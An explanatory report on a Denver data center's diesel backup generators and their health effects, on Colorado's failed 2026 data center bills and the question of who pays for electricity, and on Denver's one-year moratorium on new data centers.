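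The company expects to use much less. Spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski told Oldham that the generators should run less than 50 hours a year, and that those at CoreSite's other Denver buildings average as few as 10. Ten hours per engine at full load would produce about 4.6 tons of NOx, less than a fifth of the annual limit. Many tests produce less than that; CoreSite's June notice describes brief runs with no load, followed by longer ones at the load DE3 would need in an emergency.

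CoreSite has also defended where it put the engines. Ruszkowski told CPR News that they face inward, and that the company considered wind, noise and appearance when choosing their position. She told Oldham that they stand toward the center of the facility to reduce neighbors' exposure. The permit requires exhaust stacks at least 46.75 feet high for half the engines and 50.75 feet for the rest. The height helps the exhaust disperse, but the senior housing is only yards away.

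### What happens in an outage

In a power failure, the limits on testing no longer apply. All 14 engines may run at once, at any hour. (Oldham's article says the permit allows only two at a time, without mentioning that this applies to non-emergency use.) The annual limits still hold. With every engine at the same load, the permit's fuel and emission factors give these results:

| Load on each engine | Diesel burned per hour | NOx per hour | Hours to reach the annual fuel limit |
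|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,092 gallons | 183 pounds | 166 |
| 50% | 1,921 gallons | 307 pounds | 95 |
| 75% | 2,783 gallons | 426 pounds | 65 |
| 100% | 3,385 gallons | 928 pounds | 54 |

The engines would probably not need to run at full load. If a full DE3 drew between 20 and 25 MW with its cooling, each of the 14 engines would run at or below half load. CoreSite could then power the building for about four days before reaching the annual fuel limit, or less if it had already burned fuel in tests that year. Han and colleagues cite a similar finding from a Virginia state report, that a data center in a long outage could reach its annual emission limits "within a few days."

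For the first 12 months of operation, the permit also limits fuel to 15,431 gallons a month. At half load, the six engines installed by June would burn that in about 19 hours, and all 14 would burn it in eight. If an outage lasted longer, CoreSite would have to shut down customers' equipment or break the permit and risk penalties. It would also need deliveries of fuel and water, since the brochure lists 24 hours of fuel and 12 hours of cooling water on site.

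CoreSite argues that the generators keep hospitals, businesses and city services online when the grid fails, which is a real benefit. But a large outage could also cause other generators across the city to run, so people near DE3 might breathe the most exhaust while their own power is out.

### Tier 2 and Tier 4 engines

Federal rules sort diesel engines into tiers by how much they may pollute. DE3's engines are Tier 2, which limits NOx and unburned hydrocarbons to a combined 4.7 grams per horsepower-hour. Tier 4 engines have to be much cleaner, and large ones usually meet the limits by treating the exhaust. In selective catalytic reduction (SCR), exhaust mixes with a urea solution and passes over a catalyst, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. Some engines also have filters that trap particles.

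Some gas turbines also use SCR, and their emissions give an idea of how much it can reduce NOx. Working from just inside Mississippi, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the turbines that power Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center, in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. They estimated that the turbines with SCR emitted about 0.04 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.46 for those without it.

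Han and colleagues note that Tier 4 generators often add cost, complexity and operating constraints. For example, the catalyst has to be hot to work, so SCR would help least in a short test without load and most in a long outage. Most backup generators at US data centers are Tier 2, according to a report that Oldham cites. CoreSite's choice was therefore normal for the industry, and the company accurately replied that DE3 will meet federal standards and burn ultra-low-sulfur diesel. Residents had asked for something better than the industry norm because of where the building is.

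The permit requires the engines to meet the Tier 4 standard only if CoreSite wants to run them to cut its electricity costs or relieve the grid, in which case it would also have to file a new notice with the state. DE3's current engines therefore can't be used for these purposes, even though the federal government decided in 2025 to allow up to 50 hours of such use.

### What health research can say about one building

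Han and colleagues produced the most widely quoted estimate of data centers' health effects. They used COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency screening model, to estimate how pollution from backup generators and from the power plants that supply data centers spreads between counties, how many people it makes ill or kills, and what that costs. They estimated that if data centers grow quickly, this pollution would cause about 1,300 premature deaths, 600,000 episodes of asthma symptoms (not new cases of the disease) and more than $20 billion in health costs in 2028.

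Power plants cause most of this harm. For 2023, the study attributes about 401 deaths to data centers' electricity and 32 to their generators. It assumes that generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, based partly on Virginia, where they emitted about 7 percent in 2023. At 7 percent of their NOx limit, DE3's generators would emit 1.7 tons a year.

Google, Microsoft and Meta objected that the researchers overestimated the use of backup generators and ignored the companies' investments in renewable energy, according to CPR News. Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the study, replied that wind and solar investments can't offset pollution next to a data center. Ren is right, but the objection about generator use matters more for a building like DE3, where emissions depend almost entirely on how often the generators run. In *A crash course on US air pollution*, Masley calls the study's estimate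 for Virginia's generators, $220 million to $300 million a year, implausibly high. Masley compares it with the $1.2 billion in annual local tax revenue from data centers in northern Virginia's two biggest data center counties, which shows that the estimate is large but not whether it is wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) focuses on electricity. It combines data on about 2,800 data centers with a pollution model and estimates annual damage at roughly $25 billion (range $10 billion to $33 billion). That is several times Han and colleagues' $6.7 billion for 2023, but it covers a later year and includes damage from greenhouse gases. Muller also finds that the damage from AI's energy use looks small compared with the possible productivity gains. Some of the pollution would be less widely spread than those economy-wide gains.

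National studies like these can't show how much illness DE3 will cause. COBRA works at the county level, so it can't distinguish the senior housing beside the generators from a house across Denver. Han and colleagues explicitly warn against using their results to support or oppose any specific project. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* examines neighborhoods within a mile of 550 data centers. It finds that the 4 million people who live there are disproportionately people of color. But it measures the total pollution in those neighborhoods, not how much the data centers added.

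Researchers have estimated the health effects of single data centers elsewhere. Qiang and colleagues used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around the Colossus 2 turbines. From April to July 2026, levels within 5 kilometers were about 50 percent higher than the average for the same days and hours in the two previous years. The researchers then estimated the turbines' emissions and used air quality models to estimate that they cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health economic risks from AI data centers* describes a similar estimate of $53 million to $99 million a year in health damage from a Virginia data center with its own gas turbines.

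Both of those sites burn gas for their everyday power, while DE3 will get its power from Xcel. The Mississippi turbines emitted NOx at a rate of about 1,900 metric tons a year, more than 80 times DE3's annual limit. But DE3's hourly emissions could be similar, even though its generators supply far less power. Its 14 diesels would emit about 140 kilograms of NOx an hour at half load and 420 at full load, compared with an average of 216 for the turbines. Any serious local harm from DE3 would therefore probably come in short episodes, which an annual average could hide.

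To estimate that harm, researchers would need to model the exhaust hour by hour, using the actual engines, stacks, winds and surrounding buildings, and then account for who lives nearby and how healthy they are. CoreSite submitted air modeling with its permit application, and the state used it to set the area around the engines that the company must fence off. Such modeling normally checks whether pollution outside the fence would exceed legal standards. But the Environmental Protection Agency treats fine particles as harmful even below its standards, so meeting them would not rule out risk.

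CoreSite tells residents that data centers have "very minimal air quality impact" and generally bring less traffic than an average office. The air quality claim is probably true of the air around DE3 on an ordinary day, when the generators aren't being tested. But it leaves out emissions from the power plants that supply the building and from the generators on days when they run.

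## The state's failed data center bills and the question of who pays for power (2026)

DE3's generators affect people nearby, but the cost of supplying data centers with electricity can fall on every Xcel customer in Colorado. State lawmakers could have decided how to divide those costs. In 2026 they considered two bills that took opposite approaches to data centers, but both died in committee, on May 7 and May 11. The legislature adjourned on May 13, and Denver's council voted for its moratorium five days later.

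### Tax breaks or rules

Representative Alex Valdez, a Denver Democrat, introduced House Bill 1030 in January with House Majority Leader Monica Duran. Senator Kyle Mullica sponsored it in the Senate. The bill would have exempted data center companies from sales and use tax on computer equipment, software, energy storage and environmental controls for 20 to 30 years, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Lawmakers had rejected a similar bill in 2025.

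Two other Democrats, Senator Cathy Kipp of Fort Collins and Representative Kyle Brown of Louisville, sponsored Senate Bill 102, which originally offered no tax break. They wanted to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills or causing the state to miss its targets for cutting greenhouse gases.

Press accounts describe the main provisions this way (a dash marks a subject they don't mention):

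| | House Bill 1030 | Senate Bill 102, before its final rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| State taxes | Sales and use tax exemption for 20 to 30 years | No exemption |
| Investment and jobs | $250 million within five years; some jobs paying at least 110% of the average local wage | — |
| Electricity supply | Renewable energy requirements, weaker than the rival bill's | Renewable energy for up to 100% of use |
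| Other customers' bills | No increase in their costs | Data centers pay the full cost of their power and of grid upgrades |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling or a similar system | Yearly reports of water use to state health officials |
| Neighbors | — | Public hearings and community benefit agreements |

The bills shared some goals, but House Bill 1030 would have imposed its conditions only on companies that accepted the exemption. Senate Bill 102 would have applied to large data centers whether or not they received anything from the state.

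Colorado's state sales tax is 2.9 percent, so a company that bought $250 million of taxable equipment would have saved about $7.3 million under House Bill 1030's exemption. It would have saved again each time it replaced its servers. In metro Denver, jobs would have had to pay about $46.65 an hour to count toward the exemption, but the bill didn't specify how many such jobs a company had to create.

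Technology and business groups supported House Bill 1030, as did labor unions, whose members would build the data centers. Environmental groups and AARP Colorado opposed it. In a statement published by Earthjustice, AARP Colorado objected that the bill as introduced lacked consumer protections. In the same statement, Kathy White, director of the Colorado Fiscal Institute, said the state couldn't afford a tax break for very rich companies while it faced a budget shortfall of nearly $1 billion. Environmental and progressive groups backed Senate Bill 102.

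Lobbying was heavy. Westword's *Both Colorado Data Center Bills Rejected in Final Days* (2026), republished from Colorado Newsline, reports that 196 lobbyists registered positions for 150 clients. Rocky Mountain Voice reports 238 lobbyists and 221 clients. Both cite the secretary of state's records, so the higher count may include later filings.

Much of the case for the tax break depended on whether data centers would come without it. The state would give up revenue for nothing if they would; otherwise it would lose no tax it could have collected, though it might still take on new costs for power and water. Industry representatives said substantial investment, especially in hyperscale data centers, required such exemptions. Kaitlin Monaghan of Vantage Data Centers predicted "huge demand" if Colorado offered significant incentives, according to TSS Colorado's *Death of second data-center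 bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards* (2026).

CoreSite's decision to build DE3 without Denver's rebate is evidence against that argument, but CoreSite had reasons to stay near downtown. A company planning a hyperscale data center can often choose among several states, so a tax break could matter more to it. TSS Colorado also reports that ten data center companies had headquarters in Colorado and that none had an in-state project large enough to qualify for House Bill 1030. DE3, which was planned to cost more than $250 million, would at least have come close to qualifying.

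In 2026, lawmakers in at least 28 of the 38 states with sales tax incentives for data centers considered bills to roll them back, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) reviewed new data center bills across the country, which he tracks for an environmental justice group. About 11 percent of the bills in the 2026 sessions would have created or increased incentives, down from 32 percent in his review a year earlier.

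### The weekend compromise

By late April, both bills had stalled. A Senate committee had heard Senate Bill 102 in March without voting on it, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that House Bill 1030 had disappeared from a committee calendar just before a hearing. Duran took her name off House Bill 1030 that month, saying she preferred to negotiate behind the scenes, though Westword still listed her as a sponsor in May. Valdez circulated a 58-page amendment with stronger environmental conditions, but it didn't win over the bill's opponents.

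On May 7, Valdez presented the amended bill to the House Energy and Environment Committee and then asked its members to postpone it indefinitely, which is how Colorado committees kill a bill. They agreed, 11 to 2. Valdez said that nothing had satisfied the environmental coalition and that Wyoming would get the economic benefits instead. Representative Junie Joseph, a Boulder Democrat, objected to the tax breaks and called for a moratorium until the state had stricter rules.

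Kipp then tried to combine the two approaches. Over the weekend of May 9 and 10, she and her allies prepared a "strike-below" amendment, which replaces a bill's entire text. It would have let data center companies compete for two 15-year tax exemptions a year from 2029 through 2034. The state would have judged applicants on clean energy, help with grid reliability, job quality, community benefits and water efficiency. The amendment would also have limited diesel backup generators and included a way to ensure that developers hired union workers.

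According to Best (2026) in *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?*, the rewritten bill kept the requirement for community review, which the dispute in Elyria-Swansea had prompted. Water caused little disagreement by then, because all sides accepted closed-loop cooling with small amounts of added water. That could have ruled out cooling towers like DE3's, depending on how the bill defined "closed-loop."

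Kipp's side sent the new text at about 10 p.m. on Sunday, for a hearing the next afternoon. Kipp arrived at the Capitol on Monday morning believing she had the votes, then saw union representatives lobbying against the bill. The electricians' and pipefitters' unions had wanted incentives, and the new version offered less than Valdez's. They also felt environmental groups had shut them out of the negotiations. Kipp disputed this and said her side had held about a hundred meetings, including some with labor. She also thought the pipefitters feared losing work as the state moved away from natural gas.

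Colorado Counties Inc., which represents county governments, also opposed the bill, and one of Best's sources said local governments thought it intruded on their authority over land use. Senator Byron Pelton, a Republican and former county commissioner, told the committee that commissioners had been texting him all morning to say the bill wasn't ready. He also found it odd that the unions opposed AI but wanted incentives for data centers, and compared them to "the trees in the forest voting for an ax."

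Utilities didn't support the bill either. A source from the sector objected to a requirement that data centers match their electricity use with clean energy every hour or every day, calling it physically impossible. Other accounts describe a looser rule requiring operators to match their use over a whole year. A data center could meet a yearly rule by buying extra solar power in summer and drawing on gas plants at night. Under an hourly rule, it would also need clean power at night. That would be difficult and expensive, but "impossible" seems too strong, since batteries can store solar power for later.

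Several senators also told Kipp that they didn't want to rewrite such an important bill with three days left in the session. She asked the Senate Transportation and Energy Committee to postpone it indefinitely, which it did unanimously. Governor Jared Polis's staff had worked to pass the compromise, but only after Valdez's bill died. "Another week and we could have landed it," Kipp told Best. That may be optimistic, given how many groups objected. Most of the people Best spoke to wouldn't be quoted by name.

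Kipp argued that the public was on her side. She cited an April poll for the group Conservation Colorado, in which 91 percent of 800 likely voters agreed that the state should have "common-sense rules" to protect people and natural resources from unrestricted data center growth. Best found the poll confusing because it also gave a "net" agreement of 82 percent. The two figures are consistent if 9 percent disagreed, since net agreement usually means the share who agree minus the share who disagree. But few people would reject common-sense rules, and the statement didn't mention tax breaks, union labor or hourly matching, all of which the negotiators were fighting about.

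Senator Lisa Cutter, who chaired the committee, said that Colorado now had neither incentives nor guardrails. The state had no tax breaks or rules written for data centers, but Colorado law lets utilities offer temporary discounts, called economic development rates, to attract large new customers. A 2025 law, House Bill 25-1177, allowed these discounts to last up to 25 years, according to Vilonen and colleagues. In April 2026, the PUC approved such rates for Black Hills Energy, which serves the Pueblo area. The commission limited them to businesses whose choice of where to locate or expand depends on the discount, and required those businesses to cover their own direct costs.

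### How a data center changes other customers' bills

A utility has fixed costs, such as power plants and lines, and costs that rise with use, mainly fuel. A new data center can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs, or raise them by forcing the utility to build more plants and lines. Synapse (2026) describes both effects in a policy guide for New Mexico's utility regulators, and adds the risk that a utility builds for a customer who never arrives.

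An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the terms. Suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, has fixed costs of $600 million a year, and spends $40 on fuel for each megawatt-hour. If every customer pays the average cost, the price is $100 per megawatt-hour. A home that uses 8.1 megawatt-hours a year, the Colorado average, then pays $810 a year.

Now a data center wants to buy 1 million megawatt-hours a year, or about 114 MW running nonstop. Four outcomes are possible, among others:

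| What happens | Other customers' price per megawatt-hour | Change in the home's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| The existing plants and lines have enough room | $94.55 | $44 less |
| The utility needs new plants and lines costing $90 million a year, and everyone pays the average price | $102.73 | $22 more |
| The utility builds them, but the data center never opens | $109.00 | $73 more |
| The data center pays for its fuel and the new plants and lines, plus $20 million a year toward the old ones | $98.00 | $16 less |

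In the second row, the data center costs $130 million a year to serve but pays only about $103 million, and the other customers cover the difference. If everyone pays the average price, the home's bill falls only if new equipment costs less than $60 million a year. The last row shows the result utilities promise when they say data centers will pay their own way and help everyone else.

The example doesn't account for when the data center uses power. A utility has to build enough capacity for the hours of highest demand, so it may need fewer new plants if a data center can cut its use in those hours. Some data centers could do this by switching to their generators, but DE3's air permit doesn't allow that with its current engines.

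Most of the direct evidence on how data centers affect bills comes from outside Colorado. Vilonen and colleagues cite a report by the independent market monitor for PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The monitor concluded that data center growth was the main reason for tight supplies and high prices in PJM's capacity market, which pays power suppliers to have plants available. When demand there grows faster than supply, the price rises for everyone, including customers who use no more power than before.

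Xcel's Colorado customers pay for power plants through rates that the PUC approves, so a shortage wouldn't raise their bills through PJM's auctions. PJM's experience shows that data centers can raise other people's bills, but it's a poor guide to how much they would raise them in Denver. National electricity prices, which have risen faster than inflation since 2022, don't settle the question either, because they also reflect the cost of maintaining and financing the grid and running power plants.

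Forecasting may be the bigger problem for Colorado. Developers can propose the same data center to several utilities while looking for the best terms, and each utility may then plan for a building that only one of them will serve. If a utility builds too much, its remaining customers may have to pay for the excess, as in the third row of the table.

### Xcel's forecast and its proposed tariff

Xcel serves about 1.6 million electricity customers in Colorado. In April 2026, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the company expected large-load customers, such as data centers, to make up two-thirds of its new electricity demand. HPPR (2026), a public radio station that carried the same story, reported that the forecast covers five years.

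After decades of nearly flat demand, Xcel has proposed a plan that could add more than 6,000 MW of generation, which would be the most the PUC has ever approved at once. Data centers are only one reason for the plan. Xcel also expects people to buy electric cars and heat their homes with electricity, and oil and gas companies to electrify their fields. Because several kinds of growth may require a new plant, it is harder to work out which customers should pay for it.

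Xcel has a financial interest in this growth because investor-owned utilities can include a return for shareholders in their prices, so new plants and lines can increase profits. Walton (2026), in *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year*, reports that Xcel plans to invest $60 billion from 2026 through 2030 across all the states it serves. The company also sees a further $10 billion in possible projects, including plants and lines for data centers.

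The PUC was concerned that data centers could drive up rates, so it ordered Xcel to write a large-load tariff, a public set of prices and conditions for very big customers. Without one, utilities often sign individual contracts with data centers, and these are often confidential. Xcel filed its proposal on April 2. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter* gives the main terms:

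- The tariff would apply to customers that need 50 MW or more, and might apply to new customers that need between 20 and 50 MW.
- They would pay for the lines, substations, grid connections and new generating capacity needed to serve them.
- They would sign contracts for at least 15 years.
- They would make minimum monthly payments, and pay a charge if they ended the contract early.

The last two conditions address the risk that a utility builds for a data center that then closes or uses less power than it promised. Such terms are becoming common. Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, describes research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found the number of large-load tariffs utilities have adopted or proposed has risen sharply since early 2025. The average size at which the tariffs apply to a customer has also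 risen.

DE3 at full load would be close to the tariff's lower threshold of 20 MW. CoreSite's full campus, at about 66 MW, would exceed the 50 MW threshold if Xcel counted the three buildings as one customer. If Xcel counted them separately, the tariff's protections might not apply to any of them. The tariff would go further than CoreSite's promise to pay for a substation because it also covers the cost of new generation.

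Xcel says the proposal would make data centers and other large users "pay their own way," according to tED Magazine's *Xcel Energy Proposes Tariff for Colorada Data Centers*. Consumer advocates want the same thing but disagree with Xcel about whether its terms would achieve it. Much depends on which costs the PUC attributes to data centers. The cost of a wind farm or a long transmission line that also serves homes is harder to assign than the cost of a substation beside a data center.

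In June, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) admitted 21 parties to the case besides Xcel, some of them coalitions. Its *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) summarizes their concerns. The state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate asked for a hearing. Energy Outreach Colorado, which helps low-income households pay their energy bills, worried that data centers might not pay the full cost of serving them. Climax Molybdenum, a mining company and one of Xcel's largest customers, was concerned about how the PUC would define and divide the added costs. Google and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, joined because the tariff would affect what data centers pay.

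Denver joined as well, telling the PUC that fast growth in data centers, if poorly regulated, could interfere with the city's plans to cut carbon emissions, and that the tariff could shift costs between customers. Denver can't set Xcel's rates, but it can file evidence and arguments with the PUC, which does.

Xcel wanted the tariff to take effect on May 3. The PUC suspended it for 120 days, which would have run to the end of August, and the case continued into the fall. *Answer Testimony of Courtney C. Fieldman*, by an expert witness, examines the minimum monthly bill and the "take-or-pay" terms, which charge a customer for an agreed amount of power even if it doesn't use it. In October, campaigners were still encouraging people to comment on the proposal through the *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026). The PUC does not appear to have ruled by early December.

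Xcel had already asked, in a separate case in November 2025, for another $356 million a year, which would raise the average residential bill by about $9.94 a month. The PUC's newsletter doesn't attribute that request to data centers, but households facing such an increase have reason to worry about another one.

### Plans for the 2027 session

The legislature will return to data centers in its next session, which opens on January 11, 2027. Lawmakers expect to consider proposals ranging from a moratorium to tax incentives, according to *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (Slevin, CPR News, November 30, 2026).

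Joseph is drafting a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers that would last until the state has comprehensive rules to protect communities, water and affordable energy. In July, the Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate's *CCLC Hyperscale Data Center Policy Goals* (2026) had called for a similar halt and for an end to state and local tax incentives for these data centers under current conditions. A hyperscale moratorium would probably not affect DE3 or most of Denver's other data centers because they are much too small.

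Kipp and Brown are preparing a new regulatory bill. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) reports that they have kept talking with unions, developers and technology companies, and are starting from the failed compromise. They wouldn't say how the new bill might differ from it. In May, Kipp told senators that her next bill would include incentives, but she now expects little support for tax breaks because data centers have become less popular.

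She still expects someone to introduce a rival bill with incentives like Valdez's. Valdez can't do it himself because term limits have ended his time in the House. Polis, who wanted to attract data centers, will also be out of office.

His successor, Governor-elect Phil Weiser, has promised to make data center regulation, including protection against higher electric bills, one of the first things he signs into law. But he is open to tax incentives in places that are losing coal plants, such as Pueblo and northwestern Colorado, if the towns want data centers. Such incentives could win back some of the unions' support without a tax break in Denver, but they could also revive the environmental groups' objections to subsidies.

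Local governments may want something different from the state. At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have passed moratoriums, according to the Colorado Municipal League. Its lobbyist, Bev Stables, said lawmakers could direct state officials to give local governments a framework for regulating data centers. Such a framework might avoid some of the opposition that counties raised in May if it left land-use decisions to them.

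Colorado's regular sessions last up to 120 days, so this one should end by May 10, less than two weeks before Denver's moratorium expires. Unless lawmakers act early, Denver will have to draft its own rules before it knows what the state will require.

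## The moratorium ordinance: what it stops, what it exempts and how it ends (February to May 2026)

On February 23, 2026, Mayor Mike Johnston and several council members announced plans to pause new data centers in Denver while the city wrote rules for them, but they did not agree on what should follow the pause.

Johnston wanted Denver to end up with more data centers. The Center Square reported that in the video he recorded downtown, he acknowledged a need for them and said the right regulations would let the city "build data centers that protect all of our values." He hoped to make Denver a world headquarters for technology and one of the first cities to run entirely on renewable power. The Denver Gazette describes Johnston as a major supporter of AI who was counting on it to make city government more efficient and bring in revenue when Denver had a $200 million budget gap.

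Councilman Paul Kashmann, one of the ordinance's sponsors, wasn't sure that Denver should allow any more data centers. In the joint announcement, which appears in Mile High CRE's *Denver Announces Moratorium on New Data Centers*, he referred to "distance between the Mayor's view and mine." He wanted to find out whether regulations "will or will not make additional data center development possible." Councilman Darrell Watson was closer to the mayor's view and promised "common-sense legislation" to manage the industry's growth.

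Councilwoman Stacie Gilmore had already gone further than any of them by calling for a ban at a town hall the week before, according to Westword's *Denver Mayor Wants to Pull the Plug on New Data Centers…for Now*. One of her reasons was that well water turns brown near data centers, but most Denver homes get treated water from Denver Water, so this would matter little in the city.

People who wanted more data centers and people who wanted none could both support a pause, because it postponed that decision. By August, Johnston himself was listing a permanent ban among the city's options, Denver7 reported.

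The announcement promised a review of land, energy and water use, zoning, and "affordability for ratepayers," according to The Colorado Sun. Affordability depends mostly on the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC). The city expected the review to take several months, which The Denver Gazette took to be the length of the moratorium. By March 2, Axios was reporting a plan for a one-year moratorium.

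### From announcement to law

Kashmann, Watson and Councilwoman Serena Gonzales-Gutierrez sponsored the measure, Council Bill 26-0431. The council's Community Planning and Housing Committee approved it on March 31, according to tldrgov's agenda summary, *Community Planning and Housing* (2026).

After a committee approves a bill, the full council votes on it twice. At the first vote, the council orders the bill published so that the public can read it before the final vote. The council held the first vote on April 13 and set a public hearing for May 18, the date Grigsby (2026) had given in advance in *Denver council considers data center moratorium and multimillion dollar contracts*. The council passed the bill unanimously after the hearing that day, and it took effect on May 21.

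tldrgov's *Mayor-Council* (2026) marks the moratorium as "Passed" on April 7, nearly six weeks before the final vote. The mayor and council met that day to go over pending business.

Developers therefore had 87 days between the announcement and the start of the moratorium to apply under the old rules. There is no sign that they rushed to do so. In February, city officials told The Denver Gazette that they knew of no planned data centers in Denver apart from CoreSite's. A few days before the final vote, the newspaper's *Data centers, Rossonian Hotel on Denver City Council agenda* still described DE3 as the only permitted data center under construction. So the only known projects the moratorium could delay at first were CoreSite's second and third buildings.

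### What the ordinance pauses

Headlines often describe the measure as a halt to construction, but it works by halting paperwork. According to Oladimeji (2026), in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers*, the city may not accept, process or approve three kinds of application for data centers:

- zoning permits
- site development plans
- amendments

Refusing to accept applications blocks new projects, and refusing to process them freezes any filed before May 21 that staff had not yet approved. The halt on amendments presumably prevents a developer from getting a warehouse approved and then changing the plan to a data center.

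Oladimeji's list does not include building permits, but a developer needs a zoning permit first, so a new project can't reach the building permit stage. A project that already has its zoning permit can continue to the next step.

According to the city's agenda, the bill applies only to projects where a data center is "the proposed primary use." Accounts of the ordinance mention no minimum size, so it appears to treat a 1 MW building the same as a 100 MW one. They also don't quote its definition of a data center, and the exact wording could decide whether the moratorium covers a building with several uses.

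*Colorado Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local pauses on infrastructure projects, attributes the moratorium to the city's lack of data center rules and to concerns about water, energy, noise, air quality, siting, harm to vulnerable communities, and other customers having to pay data centers' power costs. It predicted that the city would consider changes to its zoning, building, energy and climate codes. City officials said that 71 percent of Colorado cities also had no data center rules, according to Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction*.

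The ordinance's one-year term runs until May 21, 2027, though the council could extend it. The bill also had what *Colorado Moratoria* calls an "alternate expiration," tied to the adoption of new rules, so the city could start accepting applications sooner if the council adopted those rules early.

The moratorium doesn't limit how much electricity or water Denver's existing data centers use. Operators can fill empty racks or replace conventional servers with GPU servers. Neither change affects what the building is used for, so neither would normally require a new zoning permit, although major electrical or cooling work could require other permits. Denver's data centers could therefore use considerably more power by May 2027 even if nobody builds a new one.

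### How it applies to four projects

The city would refuse an application for a new 100 MW data center. Choosing a different industrial district wouldn't help, because the moratorium applies citywide. Calling the building a kind of warehouse, as city staff did when they approved DE3, shouldn't help either, because the moratorium depends on what the building would mainly be used for.

An office with a server room could go ahead during the moratorium. A law firm's servers, for example, support the law firm, which is the primary use of the property. The same reasoning would cover a hospital or a supermarket.

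It is less clear whether the moratorium would apply if a company rented a floor of the same office tower and filled it with other businesses' servers. The data center might take up only a small part of the tower, but it would be a separate business that didn't support the other tenants. A zoning code can recognize more than one primary use in a building, so the moratorium could well cover that floor. This matters in Denver because few data centers there fill an entire building.

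Oladimeji reports that the moratorium excludes facilities focused mainly on communications or telecommunications, so a new telephone exchange could go ahead. Exchanges, which house the equipment that connects calls and data lines, look much like data centers inside, with racks, cooling, batteries and generators.

That exemption could also be the easiest to apply too broadly. A "carrier hotel" is a building where many telecommunications companies connect their networks, and its owner often rents out space for ordinary servers too. City staff would have to decide which activity was the main one, perhaps by comparing floor space or power use. Without some exemption, though, the moratorium could have delayed routine work on the phone and internet networks that residents use.

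The moratorium stops CoreSite's second building, a new data center on a campus where the first is nearly finished, although reports have described the second building's status differently.

### Why DE3 is exempt and the later buildings are not

City leaders said they exempted DE3 because construction was far along and the city had already given the developer its approvals, according to Denver7. The exemption also follows from how the moratorium works, since DE3 had its site development plan and permits and the city had no application left to refuse.

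Wilson (2026), in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*, describes an ordinance that exempted operating data centers and construction that already had permits. According to Mile High CRE, the city said in August that the cutoff was May 2026, so data centers with earlier permits are unaffected.

CoreSite's second and third buildings had no such permits. In March, planning department spokesperson Alex Foster told Axios that the moratorium would not stop the campus's future phases, but that they would have to follow any new regulations. But in May, Denver7 reported that later phases would halt during the moratorium, and Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*, said the moratorium blocked both buildings.

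Foster may have meant that the moratorium would not cancel the buildings permanently. He was also speaking four weeks before the committee took up the bill. According to the later reports, CoreSite can't get the permits it needs while the pause lasts. Once the pause ends, the company can apply again, and The Gazette reports that both buildings would then be subject to any new regulations.

The moratorium halts the zoning permits that CoreSite needs for its second and third buildings, even though the company might argue that the city approved all three with the site plan. Changing the design would probably require an amendment, which the moratorium also halts.

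The delay may have little effect on CoreSite, which doesn't expect to put up either building before 2030, three years after the moratorium is due to end. Rules that the city adopts in the meantime could affect the buildings much more, for instance by limiting their use of water for cooling or requiring cleaner generators.

On the day of the vote, a CoreSite spokesperson told Denver7, "This moratorium is not about CoreSite." That is true of DE3, but the company's other two buildings were the only future data centers the city had said it knew about.

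### Whether new rules can reach DE3

DE3 is exempt from the moratorium but may still have to follow the rules that come after it. The February announcement said only that existing and permitted data centers "may be expected to follow new guidelines." In August, Watson was more definite, telling Denver7 that the CoreSite building "will be held accountable for any of those new regulations as well."

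Colorado law makes that unlikely for some kinds of rules. A property owner can gain a vested right to finish and use a project as the government approved it, even if the zoning later changes. Under the state's vested property rights statute, this right comes from approval of a "site specific development plan" and normally lasts three years. A local government can override it if it pays compensation or finds a serious hazard that it could not reasonably have discovered earlier. The owner must still obey rules that apply to all property, such as building and fire codes.

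DE3's site plan may not have created a right under this statute, which refers to approval after notice and a public hearing, because city staff approved the plan without a hearing. But Colorado courts have also protected owners who spent substantial sums in reliance on a valid building permit. CoreSite had its permits and had nearly finished an expensive building, so Denver would have a very weak case for stopping it from opening.

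The second and third buildings are in a weaker position because CoreSite has no permits for them and has not started construction. Even if the site plan created a three-year right for the whole campus in March 2025, that right would expire in March 2028, well before the company expects to build them. The city could have agreed to a longer period, but neither side has mentioned such an agreement.

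Once DE3 is operating, a second principle will protect it. A lawful use that no longer fits the rules after a zoning change can generally continue as a "nonconforming use," although the city can restrict its expansion. If the city ordered DE3 to close, CoreSite would probably demand compensation.

Neither protection exempts a building from all later regulation. Denver already applies some newer rules to older buildings. Under Energize Denver, a 2021 ordinance, existing commercial and apartment buildings of at least 25,000 square feet have to meet energy targets, even though most of them went up long before the council passed it. DE3's prospects under new rules would therefore depend on what each rule required:

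| Possible new rule | Would it probably apply to DE3? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A public hearing before approval | No | City staff have already approved the building |
| A minimum distance from homes | No | CoreSite would have to move or close a lawful building |
| Public reports of power and water use | Yes, if the council includes existing data centers | CoreSite could comply without rebuilding anything |
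| A stricter citywide noise limit | Yes | It would regulate the building's operation and apply to other properties too |
| A ban on cooling towers | Doubtful | CoreSite would have to replace a cooling system that the city approved |

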